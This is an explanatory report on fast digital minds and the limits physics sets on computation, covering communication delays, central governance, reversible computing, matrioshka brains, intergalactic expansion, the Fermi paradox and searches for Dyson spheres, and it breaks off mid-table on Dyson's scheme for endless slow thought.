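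Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's estimate of how slowly emulations might run. Running a mind requires computing, whose cost rises with speed, and memory, whose cost stays about the same at any speed. Halving the speed of a fairly fast mind therefore nearly halves its total cost. Once memory costs more than computing, slowing down further saves very little, so the slowest minds should run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

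Hanson used the prices of computing and memory to estimate that speed at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A mind that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years. Grace gives an hour for the slowest speed and a thousand years for the fastest, though the second figure should be about 14,000 years.

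The universe would seem small to a mind running at a ten-billionth of human speed. It would get a reply from the nearest star in 0.03 subjective seconds, and a message could cross the Milky Way in about five subjective minutes. But 1,000 years of outside history would pass in three subjective seconds, so the mind would have to trust others to look after its hardware. Hanson notes that running slowly is a cheap form of retirement, but that an unstable civilisation could cut that retirement short.

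Running minds more slowly needn't reduce the total amount of thinking, because the same computers could run 1,000 minds at a thousandfold speedup instead of one at a millionfold. A civilisation that slowed its minds to stay in touch would lose speed mainly on problems that one mind has to work through step by step.

### Could one power govern a fast world?

A stronger version of the argument about delays is that very fast civilisations could never form a singleton, and perhaps couldn't keep even a world government or a world market, because the capital would always be acting on outdated information. Sandberg similarly argues that an empire can't hold together if a rebellious province can build an army before the capital's forces arrive.

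Faster thought wouldn't change that comparison for ordinary armies, because both sides would still have to wait for factories and ships. If a province needs a month to build weapons and the capital's ships need a week to arrive, the capital has the advantage whether its citizens think at human speed or a million times faster.

Delays matter more when an attack needs only thought. Suppose rebels on the far side of the Earth need one subjective year to design a computer attack. At a millionfold speedup, they would take 32 seconds. The capital could learn of the plot and send back orders in 0.13 seconds, leaving plenty of time to stop it. At a billionfold, the rebels would finish in 0.03 seconds, before a warning could reach the capital. Delays therefore rule out central control of some threats at a billionfold speedup, but the argument is much weaker at a millionfold.

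A government could also act locally. Sandberg observes that empires dealt with slow messages by giving power to local governors, and that large organisations have fast subsystems at their lower levels. Digital rulers could go further and station copies of themselves everywhere. Two identical copies that face the same facts will reach the same decision without communicating, so they need to exchange messages only about their differences.

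But the copies would start to change as soon as they had different experiences. A century of subjective time passes in 53 minutes at a millionfold speedup and in three seconds at a billionfold. Sandberg warns that fast minds also accumulate changes quickly, and that a system that changes too much can lose its identity. A local governor might come to prefer independence long before an inspector arrived.

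Backups offer a partial remedy. Hanson thinks it would be practical for emulations to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A government could restart each governor from an approved copy once a subjective year, so that none had time to drift far. The governors would lose whatever they had learned during the year, unless they could pass it on in writing. They would also share the same flaws, so a rebel who learned how to deceive one could deceive the rest.

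Hanson thinks emulations would make strong central rulers more feasible. Rulers could run faster than their subjects and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of themselves. They could also reassure wary citizens with what he calls a safe, a sealed computer in which a copy of the ruler reveals its secrets to a copy of a citizen. The citizen's copy can send out only a single bit, such as a yes or no to whether the ruler is justified, so the secrets stay inside. But the faster rulers run, the more distant every province seems to them.

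A world government might prefer to limit how fast minds could run. If the limit were 1,000 times human speed, a message would cross the Earth in about a subjective minute, and officials everywhere could deal with a crisis within a subjective hour. Citizens might also benefit from a limit, since Hanson lists minds that run too fast among the likely market failures of his imagined economy. Running a mind 1,000 times faster than the limit would take about 1,000 times as much computing and power, which would be hard to hide, but each undetected hour would give that mind 114 subjective years of thinking.

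## How much thinking do the laws of physics allow?

Even if machines were no more efficient than the human brain, the Sun's power could run more than 10¹⁵ times as many minds as there are people today. The best machines that physics allows might run hundreds of millions of times that number, or hardly any more, depending on how much computing a brain does. Physics limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, how fast it can work, how much it can store and how quickly it can get rid of heat.

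### Four limits

Every time a computer erases a bit, it has to give off some heat. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before, the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this takes at least

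energy per bit = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times lower.

Speed has a separate limit, which Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derived from quantum mechanics. If a machine's average energy is *E* above the lowest it could have, then

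operations per second ≤ 4*E* ÷ *h*

where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows 6 × 10³³ operations a second. An operation here is a change between two states that an observer could tell apart with certainty, which Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat as the smallest possible step of a computation. The machine doesn't use this energy up, so it can keep working with the same joule. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't help, because a hundred parts that share one joule each run at a hundredth of the speed.

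The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

bits ≤ 2π*ER* ÷ (ħ*c* ln 2)

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is *h* divided by 2π. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, this comes to about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec guessed that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to encode a brain, so storage is unlikely to run out because of Bekenstein's bound. Sandberg notes that other limits are much tighter in practice.

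Heat is a more practical problem. In space, a computer can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate of

power = σ*AT*⁴

where *A* is its surface area and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At room temperature, each square metre gets rid of about 460 watts. A larger machine has less surface for its volume, so it gets hotter unless its parts do less. A ball that produced heat as densely as a brain does could be only about 11 centimetres in radius if its surface had to stay at body temperature.

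Running hotter lets a machine erase bits faster, but each erasure takes more energy. Doubling the temperature lets a surface radiate 16 times as much heat and doubles the energy needed for each erasure, so the machine can erase eight times as many bits per second using 16 times the power.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if the laws of physics were its only limit. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so this "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. This figure is far below Bekenstein's bound because Lloyd counted only the states that radiation in a one-litre box could have.

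Nobody could build anything close to the ultimate laptop. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles. To use that energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvins. Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain or program such a computer.

Correcting errors would make the problem worse, because each correction erases information and produces heat. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concluded that the machine would have to run below its top speed.

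Lloyd also considered a computer made of a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores about one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform roughly 10⁴⁰ operations a second, about 50 billion times fewer than the ultimate laptop. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers this to 10³⁹ if the operations happen one after another. A computer could approach such speeds only if it hardly ever erased anything. If just one in a million of Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 29 trillion watts of heat, more power than humanity uses.

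### Computing without erasing

Some operations lose no information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three different pairs of inputs.

Engineers can avoid this loss with a gate that takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which come out unchanged. Applying the same gate again restores the original bits.

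In 1973, Charles Bennett proved that a computer can perform any computation reversibly. One way is to keep a record of every intermediate result, copy the final answer, and then run the computation backwards until the record is blank. According to Sandberg, this requires only somewhat more time and memory than ordinary computing.

A reversible computer would still have to erase some bits. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which loses information. A machine that observes the outside world also fills its memory with data that it can't always remove by reversing its operations, so it eventually has to erase some to make room.

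Cooling the machine reduces the errors that heat causes. The chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−*E/kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier the bit has to cross. With a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and 3 × 10⁻³² at 100 kelvins. At the lower temperature, errors would come mostly from other causes, such as cosmic rays.

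### Why slow thought costs less

Even a reversible operation wastes some energy if the machine performs it quickly, much as pushing a hand through water takes more effort at higher speed. In the usual designs, the waste per operation is proportional to the speed. A machine running at a tenth of its normal speed wastes a tenth as much energy on each operation and needs a hundredth of the power. The same power could run 100 such machines, which together would do ten times as much computing as the original.

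Slower minds therefore do more thinking per joule. On this rule, the power needed to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed could run a million minds at human speed, which together would do 1,000 times as much thinking as the fast one. But they would need a million times as much hardware as one human-speed mind. A civilisation with plenty of matter and little energy would get the most thinking from many slow minds.

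*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) shows that if a spherical computer erases bits at every step, its total speed can grow only in proportion to its surface area, or the square of its radius, because heat leaves through the surface. If it computes reversibly, its speed can grow with the radius to the power of 5/2, and no reversible design can do better until the machine is large enough for its gravity to matter.

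Making a sphere 100 times wider shows where the 5/2 comes from:

1. The sphere has a million times as much volume, so it has room for a million times as many parts.
2. Its surface is 10,000 times larger, so each part can give off only a hundredth as much heat as before.
3. Heat rises with the square of the speed, so each part has to run at a tenth of its former speed.
4. A million times as many parts, each running at a tenth of the speed, do 100,000 times as much computing.

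An ordinary computer would gain only a factor of 10,000.

Running a computer more slowly saves energy only up to a point. Cosmic rays and other faults damage its memory at the same rate however slowly it runs, so a very slow machine would spend most of its energy on repairs.

### Sandberg's planet-sized computers

In his 1999 study, Sandberg designed three enormous computers to see which limits would matter most. One, named Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times Earth's mass. It could not be much larger, because beyond about 9,760 kilometres its own weight would start to crush the chemical bonds in its core.

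Almost all of Zeus is wiring. Its processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the links between them take up about 2,200 times as much space. Sandberg set its temperature at 4 kelvins, at which the whole planet can radiate only ten billion watts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. That limit allows 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second, so Zeus would have to do most of its computing reversibly.

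Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers that orbit a star like the Sun at the Earth's distance. It has far more energy than Zeus and much more surface to lose heat from. By Sandberg's figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second, although signals would take many minutes to cross it.

The third design, Chronos, is a 100-kilometre sphere of quark matter, denser than an atomic nucleus. Sandberg admits that nobody knows whether quark matter can hold stable patterns. The sphere's mass would also normally form a black hole about 1.5 million kilometres wide, and he relies on rapid rotation to prevent this.

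### Matrioshka brains

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), the computer scientist Robert Bradbury called planet-sized computers obsolete. A solid machine the size of Jupiter couldn't use all of a star's power without melting, and it would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed surrounding a star with several nested shells of computers, each a swarm of separate machines in orbit. He named the design a matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls.

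The innermost machines would run on the star's light and orbit as close to it as they could without melting. Their waste heat would power the next shell out, and so on until the last shell radiated at little more than the temperature of empty space. Bradbury wanted each shell built from materials suited to its temperature. He thought this would raise the share of the star's energy in use from about 30% to between 80% and 90%, and that the whole structure would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of humanity.

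A Dyson sphere is any structure that captures most of a star's light. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) found that adding shells to reuse the same energy does not allow more computation if the computers work at the Landauer limit. At that limit, erasing a bit always adds the same amount of entropy, or disorder. The temperatures of the star and the outermost shell fix how much entropy the light can gain on its way out, and therefore how many bits the whole structure can erase.

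For example, engineers could build a shell at 300 kelvins around a star at 6,000 kelvins, then add a shell at 1,000 kelvins inside it. The inner shell would do 26% of the bit erasures and the outer one 74%, but together they would erase the same number of bits per second as the outer shell could alone. If the machinery that turns light into electricity is imperfect, adding the inner shell lowers the total. Wright concluded that "Matrioshka brains are not computationally ideal."

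Nested shells might still help if the computers were far less efficient than the Landauer limit and each operation used the same amount of energy at any temperature. The same energy could then power computing in each shell before it moved outward. Wright calculated that five shells, ranging from 1,000 kelvins down to 10, could together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's energy output. The coldest shell would have to be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. All of today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, so Bradbury's design might suit a civilisation with mediocre computers better than one with perfect ones.

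Building a bigger shell also adds relatively little computing power. A larger shell is colder, so erasing each bit takes less energy, but Wright found that doubling the mass adds only about 20% to the computing rate, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the material. Even a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. Sandberg calculated that the best temperature for a shell is 6 kelvins, twice that of empty space. By his formula, such a shell could erase about 25 times as many bits as one at room temperature, but it would need some seven million times the surface area.

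### How many minds could the Sun run?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) also gives about 10⁴⁷, for a structure that captures 90% of the Sun's light. To stay at room temperature, the structure would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, a little beyond Mars.

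Converting this into human minds requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The table uses Moravec's figure, the higher of the two that Hutter cites, and the highest suggestion from the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, which works out at very roughly 10²¹ operations a second. It assumes each operation erases one bit.

| Operations a second in one brain | Brains the Sun could run | Multiple of today's population |
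|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec) | 10³⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁶ (Hutter's higher figure) | 10³¹ | 10²¹ |
| 10²¹ (1992 workshop) | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ |

The answer varies by a factor of 100 million depending on which estimate is right. It could also be lower, because a single arithmetic operation in ordinary circuits can erase about 1,000 bits. That would make the figures in the first two rows about 1,000 times smaller.

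An estimate based on the brain's energy use is firmer because it doesn't depend on how the brain works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could power 1.9 × 10²⁵ equally efficient machines, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for every person alive.

The same 20 watts also limit how much a brain can compute. At body temperature, that power allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the workshop's estimate is right and each operation erases one bit, the brain is within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit, and engineers could do much better only with colder or reversible machines. If Moravec's lower estimate is right, they could improve on the brain's energy efficiency almost a billionfold without either.

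Today's chips are much further from the limit. The chip that Davies and colleagues assumed performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If it draws about 1,000 watts, each operation takes 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 150 million bits at the Landauer limit. Whether the brain is more efficient than the chip depends on how many operations a second it is estimated to perform. At 10¹⁶, the brain does about 200 times as many operations per joule as the chip, but at 10¹³ the chip does four or five times as many as the brain.

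If each of the chip's operations must erase about 1,000 bits, engineers could make the chip roughly 150,000 times more efficient before reaching the Landauer limit. That is about 17 doublings, or 34 years if efficiency doubled every two years.

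## Would such civilisations spread through space or turn inward?

To a mind running a million times faster than ours, the nearest star is 4.2 million subjective years away even at the speed of light. Some writers conclude that fast civilisations would stay at home and build ever smaller and denser computers. Others calculate that six hours of one star's power would be enough to launch probes at hundreds of millions of galaxies, and expect that somebody eventually would do it. The case for expansion looks stronger, though a united civilisation might decide against it. Astronomers have found no sign that anyone else has expanded.

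### The case for turning inward

One argument for staying at home is that resources sent on a starship can't earn anything at home while the ship travels. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes 42 years to reach the nearest star. If the home economy doubles every year, as Binder estimated a fully automated one might, the same resources invested at home would multiply four trillion times in that period. The probe would have to produce at least as large a return to be worth sending. Faster minds would presumably make the economy grow faster, which would make settlement an even worse investment.

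In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson gave up on the idea of surrounding a star with computers because distant minds couldn't hold a conversation. At a millionfold speedup, a reply from a spacecraft ten light-years away would take 20 million subjective years, which he called "just ridiculous". He preferred small communities in the deep ocean instead.

The futurist John Smart took the idea of turning inward furthest. His transcension hypothesis, proposed in 2012, holds that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing until it ends up in something like a black hole. He saw this as a regular process of development, like the growth of an embryo. If every civilisation follows this path, that would explain why we don't see any others. But nobody knows whether a civilisation could survive in or near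 a black hole, and Smart inferred the trend from only one civilisation, our own.

### What happens when growth at home stops

The argument against spending resources on expansion holds only while the home economy keeps growing. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and if that doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's output in 44 years. Better computers could then keep growth going until they reached the limits of physics. After that, resources kept at home would stop multiplying, so even a probe that took a thousand years to return the resources spent on it could be worthwhile. A faster civilisation would reach this point sooner.

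Keith Henson's ocean communities would run into limits even earlier. By his figures, each sphere of 28 million minds gives off 540 billion watts of heat. About 2,000 spheres would produce heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet noticeably. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a society that wanted much more energy would have to go into space for it.

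Settling other stars wouldn't bring back exponential growth, however. If settlers spread in all directions at a fixed speed, the radius of their territory grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows with the cube of time. Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic". A thousand years after the first departure, the volume takes another 260 years to double, and after a million years it takes another 260,000. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, so growth across most of it would be slower still, closer to the square of time.

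No economy can keep doubling at regular intervals by spreading through space, because settlers can't reach new resources faster than light. The attraction of other stars is their total energy. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and although most are dimmer than the Sun, together they give off tens of billions of times as much power.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and to automate any task. Their plan has five steps:

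1. Machines build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space.
2. Factories turn the material into mirrors and generators that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines. If each batch takes five years to make and put in place, the swarm is complete after 31 years, and most of Mercury disappears in the last four.
3. The swarm powers magnetic launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies.
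4. Each probe coasts until it arrives, slows down with a rocket and lands on an asteroid or planet.
5. There it builds copies of itself and a new swarm, then sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. They thought this reasonable because an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Most of the probe's mass is fuel for slowing down, so its top speed depends on its rocket.

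| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of one probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all the launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion rocket, the slowest case. These times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, that the launchers waste half of it, and that nobody uses any for anything else. Launching one fusion probe takes about three times the energy humanity uses in a year.

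If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, as in a detailed design from 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys. Dust is a more serious problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trip. Losses rise exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as much, only one probe in 700 trillion would survive. The probes would also have to work after billions of years in space, and no complex machine has yet kept working for a thousand years.

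### How many galaxies are still within reach?

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so many galaxies we can see are already too far away to visit. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord put the limit of what we could reach at about 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where the galaxies are now. We can see galaxies that are now up to about 46 billion light-years away. Even a ship that left today at the speed of light could therefore reach only about 5% of the volume of the visible universe.

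That limit shrinks by about one light-year each year, which puts three or four more galaxies out of reach. A civilisation that waited a million years to launch its probes would lose access to less than 0.02% of the galaxies now within reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching at 80% of light speed instead of 99% would lose it access to more than 80% of them. A civilisation that wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible should therefore spend a long time improving its probes before launching any.

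### Would somebody leave anyway?

Fast minds don't need patience to send a probe, because the probe can stay switched off during the journey and a mind that doesn't want to wait for news can pause itself. The delay matters mainly to a mind that wants a conversation. A civilisation might instead want a second home in case a nearby star explodes, or want more minds like its own to exist, and it can get either without ever receiving a reply. How much a mind cares about the distant future depends on its goals, and thinking faster needn't change them.

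Even if most minds prefer to stay home, a few that leave could end up with nearly everything. Tim Freeman argued this in a reply to Keith Henson's essay. If a community can produce more than one offshoot that also wants to spread, he wrote, its descendants will fill the universe with computers, though they may be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

Suppose 1,000 communities share the Sun's power equally, and only one sends out settlers. Once those settlers have the full power of 1,000 similar stars, they have a million times as much as any community that stayed. A survey before they left would have correctly found that 99.9% of communities wanted to stay, but it would have been a very poor guide to who would later control most of the energy.

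Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might want to spread through space, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and people who think they ought to fill the universe with happy lives. Criminals and oppressed minorities might leave to escape. Even a group with a billionth of the swarm's output could launch a fusion probe in about four hours.

Robin Hanson argues that selection would also change the settlers. If they moved from star to star in short hops, those who moved on fastest would claim the most new stars, and their descendants would care less and less about what they left behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches leave little time for this, since there might be only two steps between the home civilisation and its most distant colony.

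### Could a singleton refuse to expand?

Freeman's argument assumes that nobody can stop the people who want to leave. A singleton might be able to stop them, because even rebels who thought very fast would need time to build a launcher.

The authorities would have to watch for small launches as well as large ones, though. Getting a one-kilogram probe to a tenth of light speed takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in five days. They would also have to keep watching for as long as anyone might want to leave, because one successful escape would be enough to start the spread through space.

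Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the best way to prevent escapes is to get everywhere first. Even a singleton that decided not to use space would therefore have to spread through it to enforce that decision. It could send "police probes" to other galaxies with orders to leave them untouched and stop anyone else from settling them.

However, a singleton can decide only for its own civilisation. If there were 1,000 others and each had a 99% chance of staying at home for good, the chance that all of them would stay is 0.004%. This assumes that they decide independently. Smart would deny that, since he thought the same process of development guides them all. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that such a process would have to work on every group in every civilisation, whatever its values and however widely it had spread. That seems a strong claim to make about a tendency nobody has observed.

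### Where is everybody?

If expansion is so easy, it's odd that nobody seems to have done it already. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this problem over lunch with Edward Teller and other colleagues, after they had talked about flying saucers. According to *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World*, the others had changed the subject when he suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" He had worked out in his head that visitors should have arrived long ago, but he never explained his reasoning.

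Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that fairly slow starships could settle the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. The possibility of travel between galaxies makes it even harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. At 99% of light speed and with a five-billion-year start, it could have come from any of 388 million.

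*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses three kinds of explanation for why we haven't found aliens: intelligent civilisations may be rare or short-lived, rapid expansion may be too difficult, or aliens may be all around us but hidden. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives a version of the second, in which exponential growth can't last and only slow-growing civilisations survive. But slow growth may not be enough to explain their absence. Growth would have to stop almost completely, because a civilisation that doubled its number of stars only once every million years would still fill the Milky Way in 38 million years.

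Short lifetimes could also keep civilisations from detecting one another. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist at the same time without ever doing so. This assumes that every habitable Earth-like planet eventually produces intelligent life, and the explanation works only if hardly any civilisation lasts longer. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes instead that civilisations are dormant, waiting for the universe to get colder.

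We may have been wrong to expect other civilisations. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in 2018 that people had multiplied together their best guesses about how life arises and ignored how uncertain those guesses were. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the galaxy has 1,000 civilisations and a 90% chance that it has only ours. The average is about 100, but we are still far more likely to be alone in the galaxy.

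An empty sky is therefore good evidence against the combined claim that civilisations are common and that many of them expand visibly. It doesn't help us distinguish a universe with no other civilisations from one full of civilisations that turned inward, because both would look the same from here.

### Grabby aliens

In 2021, Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson proposed the "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilisations are common on the largest scales but we shouldn't expect to see them yet. Grabby civilisations spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from appearing there.

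The model tries to explain why we seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but some small stars will shine for trillions of years. If life had to get through six very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of having done so rises with the sixth power of time, so a planet that stays habitable ten times longer has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future. Hanson and his colleagues argue that they won't, because grabby civilisations will eventually take all the space, and civilisations like ours can only appear before then.

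They set the number of steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our own date is typical. They concluded that grabby civilisations must spread very fast, because otherwise we would probably see some. Suppose one sets out from a billion light-years away at 99% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its settlers arrive only ten million years after the light from their departure, which leaves little time to see them coming. If they travelled at half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years.

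On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and we might meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. These estimates are very definite given that they rest on the history of a single planet. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life, we may not be early, and the model would have much less to explain.

The model also implies that quiet, inward-looking civilisations can be common only if almost all of them stay quiet. If more than about one in 10,000 eventually became grabby, we shouldn't expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy.

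### The search for waste heat

A civilisation that uses a star's light has to get rid of the energy as heat, so astronomers can look for stars and galaxies that give off more infrared than expected. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for galaxies full of Dyson spheres. In 2015 its astronomers reported on about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite. None seemed to turn more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. About 50 were unusually bright in the infrared, but dust can cause that too.

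*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for signs of Dyson spheres and found seven candidates, A to G. All were small red stars that gave off more infrared than expected, as if something around them were absorbing roughly a tenth of their light. Later work added three more, H to J.

The WISE satellite's images are blurry, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can make the star look too bright in the infrared. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) soon reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Radio sources are common in galaxies but rare around such stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then compared the exact positions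 of the stars and the infrared light, and searched older images for faint objects nearby. In a later paper from *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) looked at candidates D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope.

| Candidates | Evidence of a background galaxy by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E | Clear: the Webb telescope shows a galaxy right beside each star |
| G | Clear: radio telescopes found an active galaxy nearby, and most of the extra infrared comes from it |
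| B, C | Strong: the extra infrared comes from beside the star, where other images show a faint object |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source lies in almost the same direction |
| F, H, J | Slight |
| I | None |

Candidate I is less promising than it looks in the table. Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of a galaxy near it, but they had found none near D either, and the Webb telescope then showed one there, whose light took more than seven billion years to reach us.

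Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy close behind it, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy had made them look brighter. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That is probably too many, because the search would have rejected some of those galaxies for other reasons, but it shows how the original estimate could have been too low.

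Neither survey rules out Dyson spheres in general. An earlier Hephaistos paper could set only weak limits on how common partial ones are, because dusty young stars look much the same. The project also looked only for structures at roughly 100 to 300 kelvins. A shell of computers at Sandberg's ideal temperature of 6 kelvins would glow mainly at wavelengths about 20 times longer than the longest that WISE observed. A civilisation that had turned inward would be even harder to find. One of Keith Henson's ocean spheres would give off about a quadrillionth of the Sun's power, too little for any existing telescope to detect from another star system.

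## How long could such a civilisation last, and how much could it think in that time?

A civilisation that had gathered the energy of a whole galaxy would still have to decide how quickly to use it. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that it could have infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy if it thought ever more slowly. His scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating under a constant dark energy, because space would then never cool below a certain temperature and every thought would need a minimum amount of energy. A civilisation might still last for more than 10⁵⁰ years, and it would get the most thinking from its energy by running slowly.

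### Dyson's endless slowdown

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) considered a universe that expands for ever and cools towards absolute zero. He assumed that the laws of physics never change and that protons never decay. He also assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised rather than on what it is made of, so life could move into a computer or even a cloud of charged dust. He accepted that if life needed flesh and liquid water, it would die out when it ran out of fuel to keep warm.

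His argument has four steps:

1. Cold minds think slowly. Dyson supposed that if you copied a creature with all its energies halved, and halved the temperature of its surroundings, the copy would live the same life at half the speed.
2. Cold thoughts are cheap. Each moment of human experience produces about 10²³ bits of disorder, by Dyson's estimate, and the energy needed to get rid of a bit is proportional to temperature. At half the temperature, each thought costs half as much and takes twice as long, so the mind needs a quarter of the power.
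3. Cold minds have trouble losing heat. The power they need falls with the square of the temperature, but the most that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, they produce heat faster than they can lose it.
4. They can solve this by hibernating. If they sleep for a growing share of the time and keep radiating while they sleep, they can go on getting colder.

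Suppose the minds' temperature and the share of time they are awake both fall as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the age of the universe. Subjective time then builds up at a rate proportional to *t*^(−2α), and the minds use energy at a rate proportional to *t*^(−3α). Over an endless future, a quantity that falls as *t*^(−p) adds up to a finite total only if *p* is greater than 1. So if α is between ⅓ and ½, the minds have infinite subjective time but use finite energy.

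Dyson chose α = ⅜ as an example. The table applies it to minds that start today at 300 kelvins.

| Age of the universe compared with today | Temperature of the minds | Share of time awake | Subjective years so far | Share of energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 9.5 K | 3% | 500 billion | 68% |
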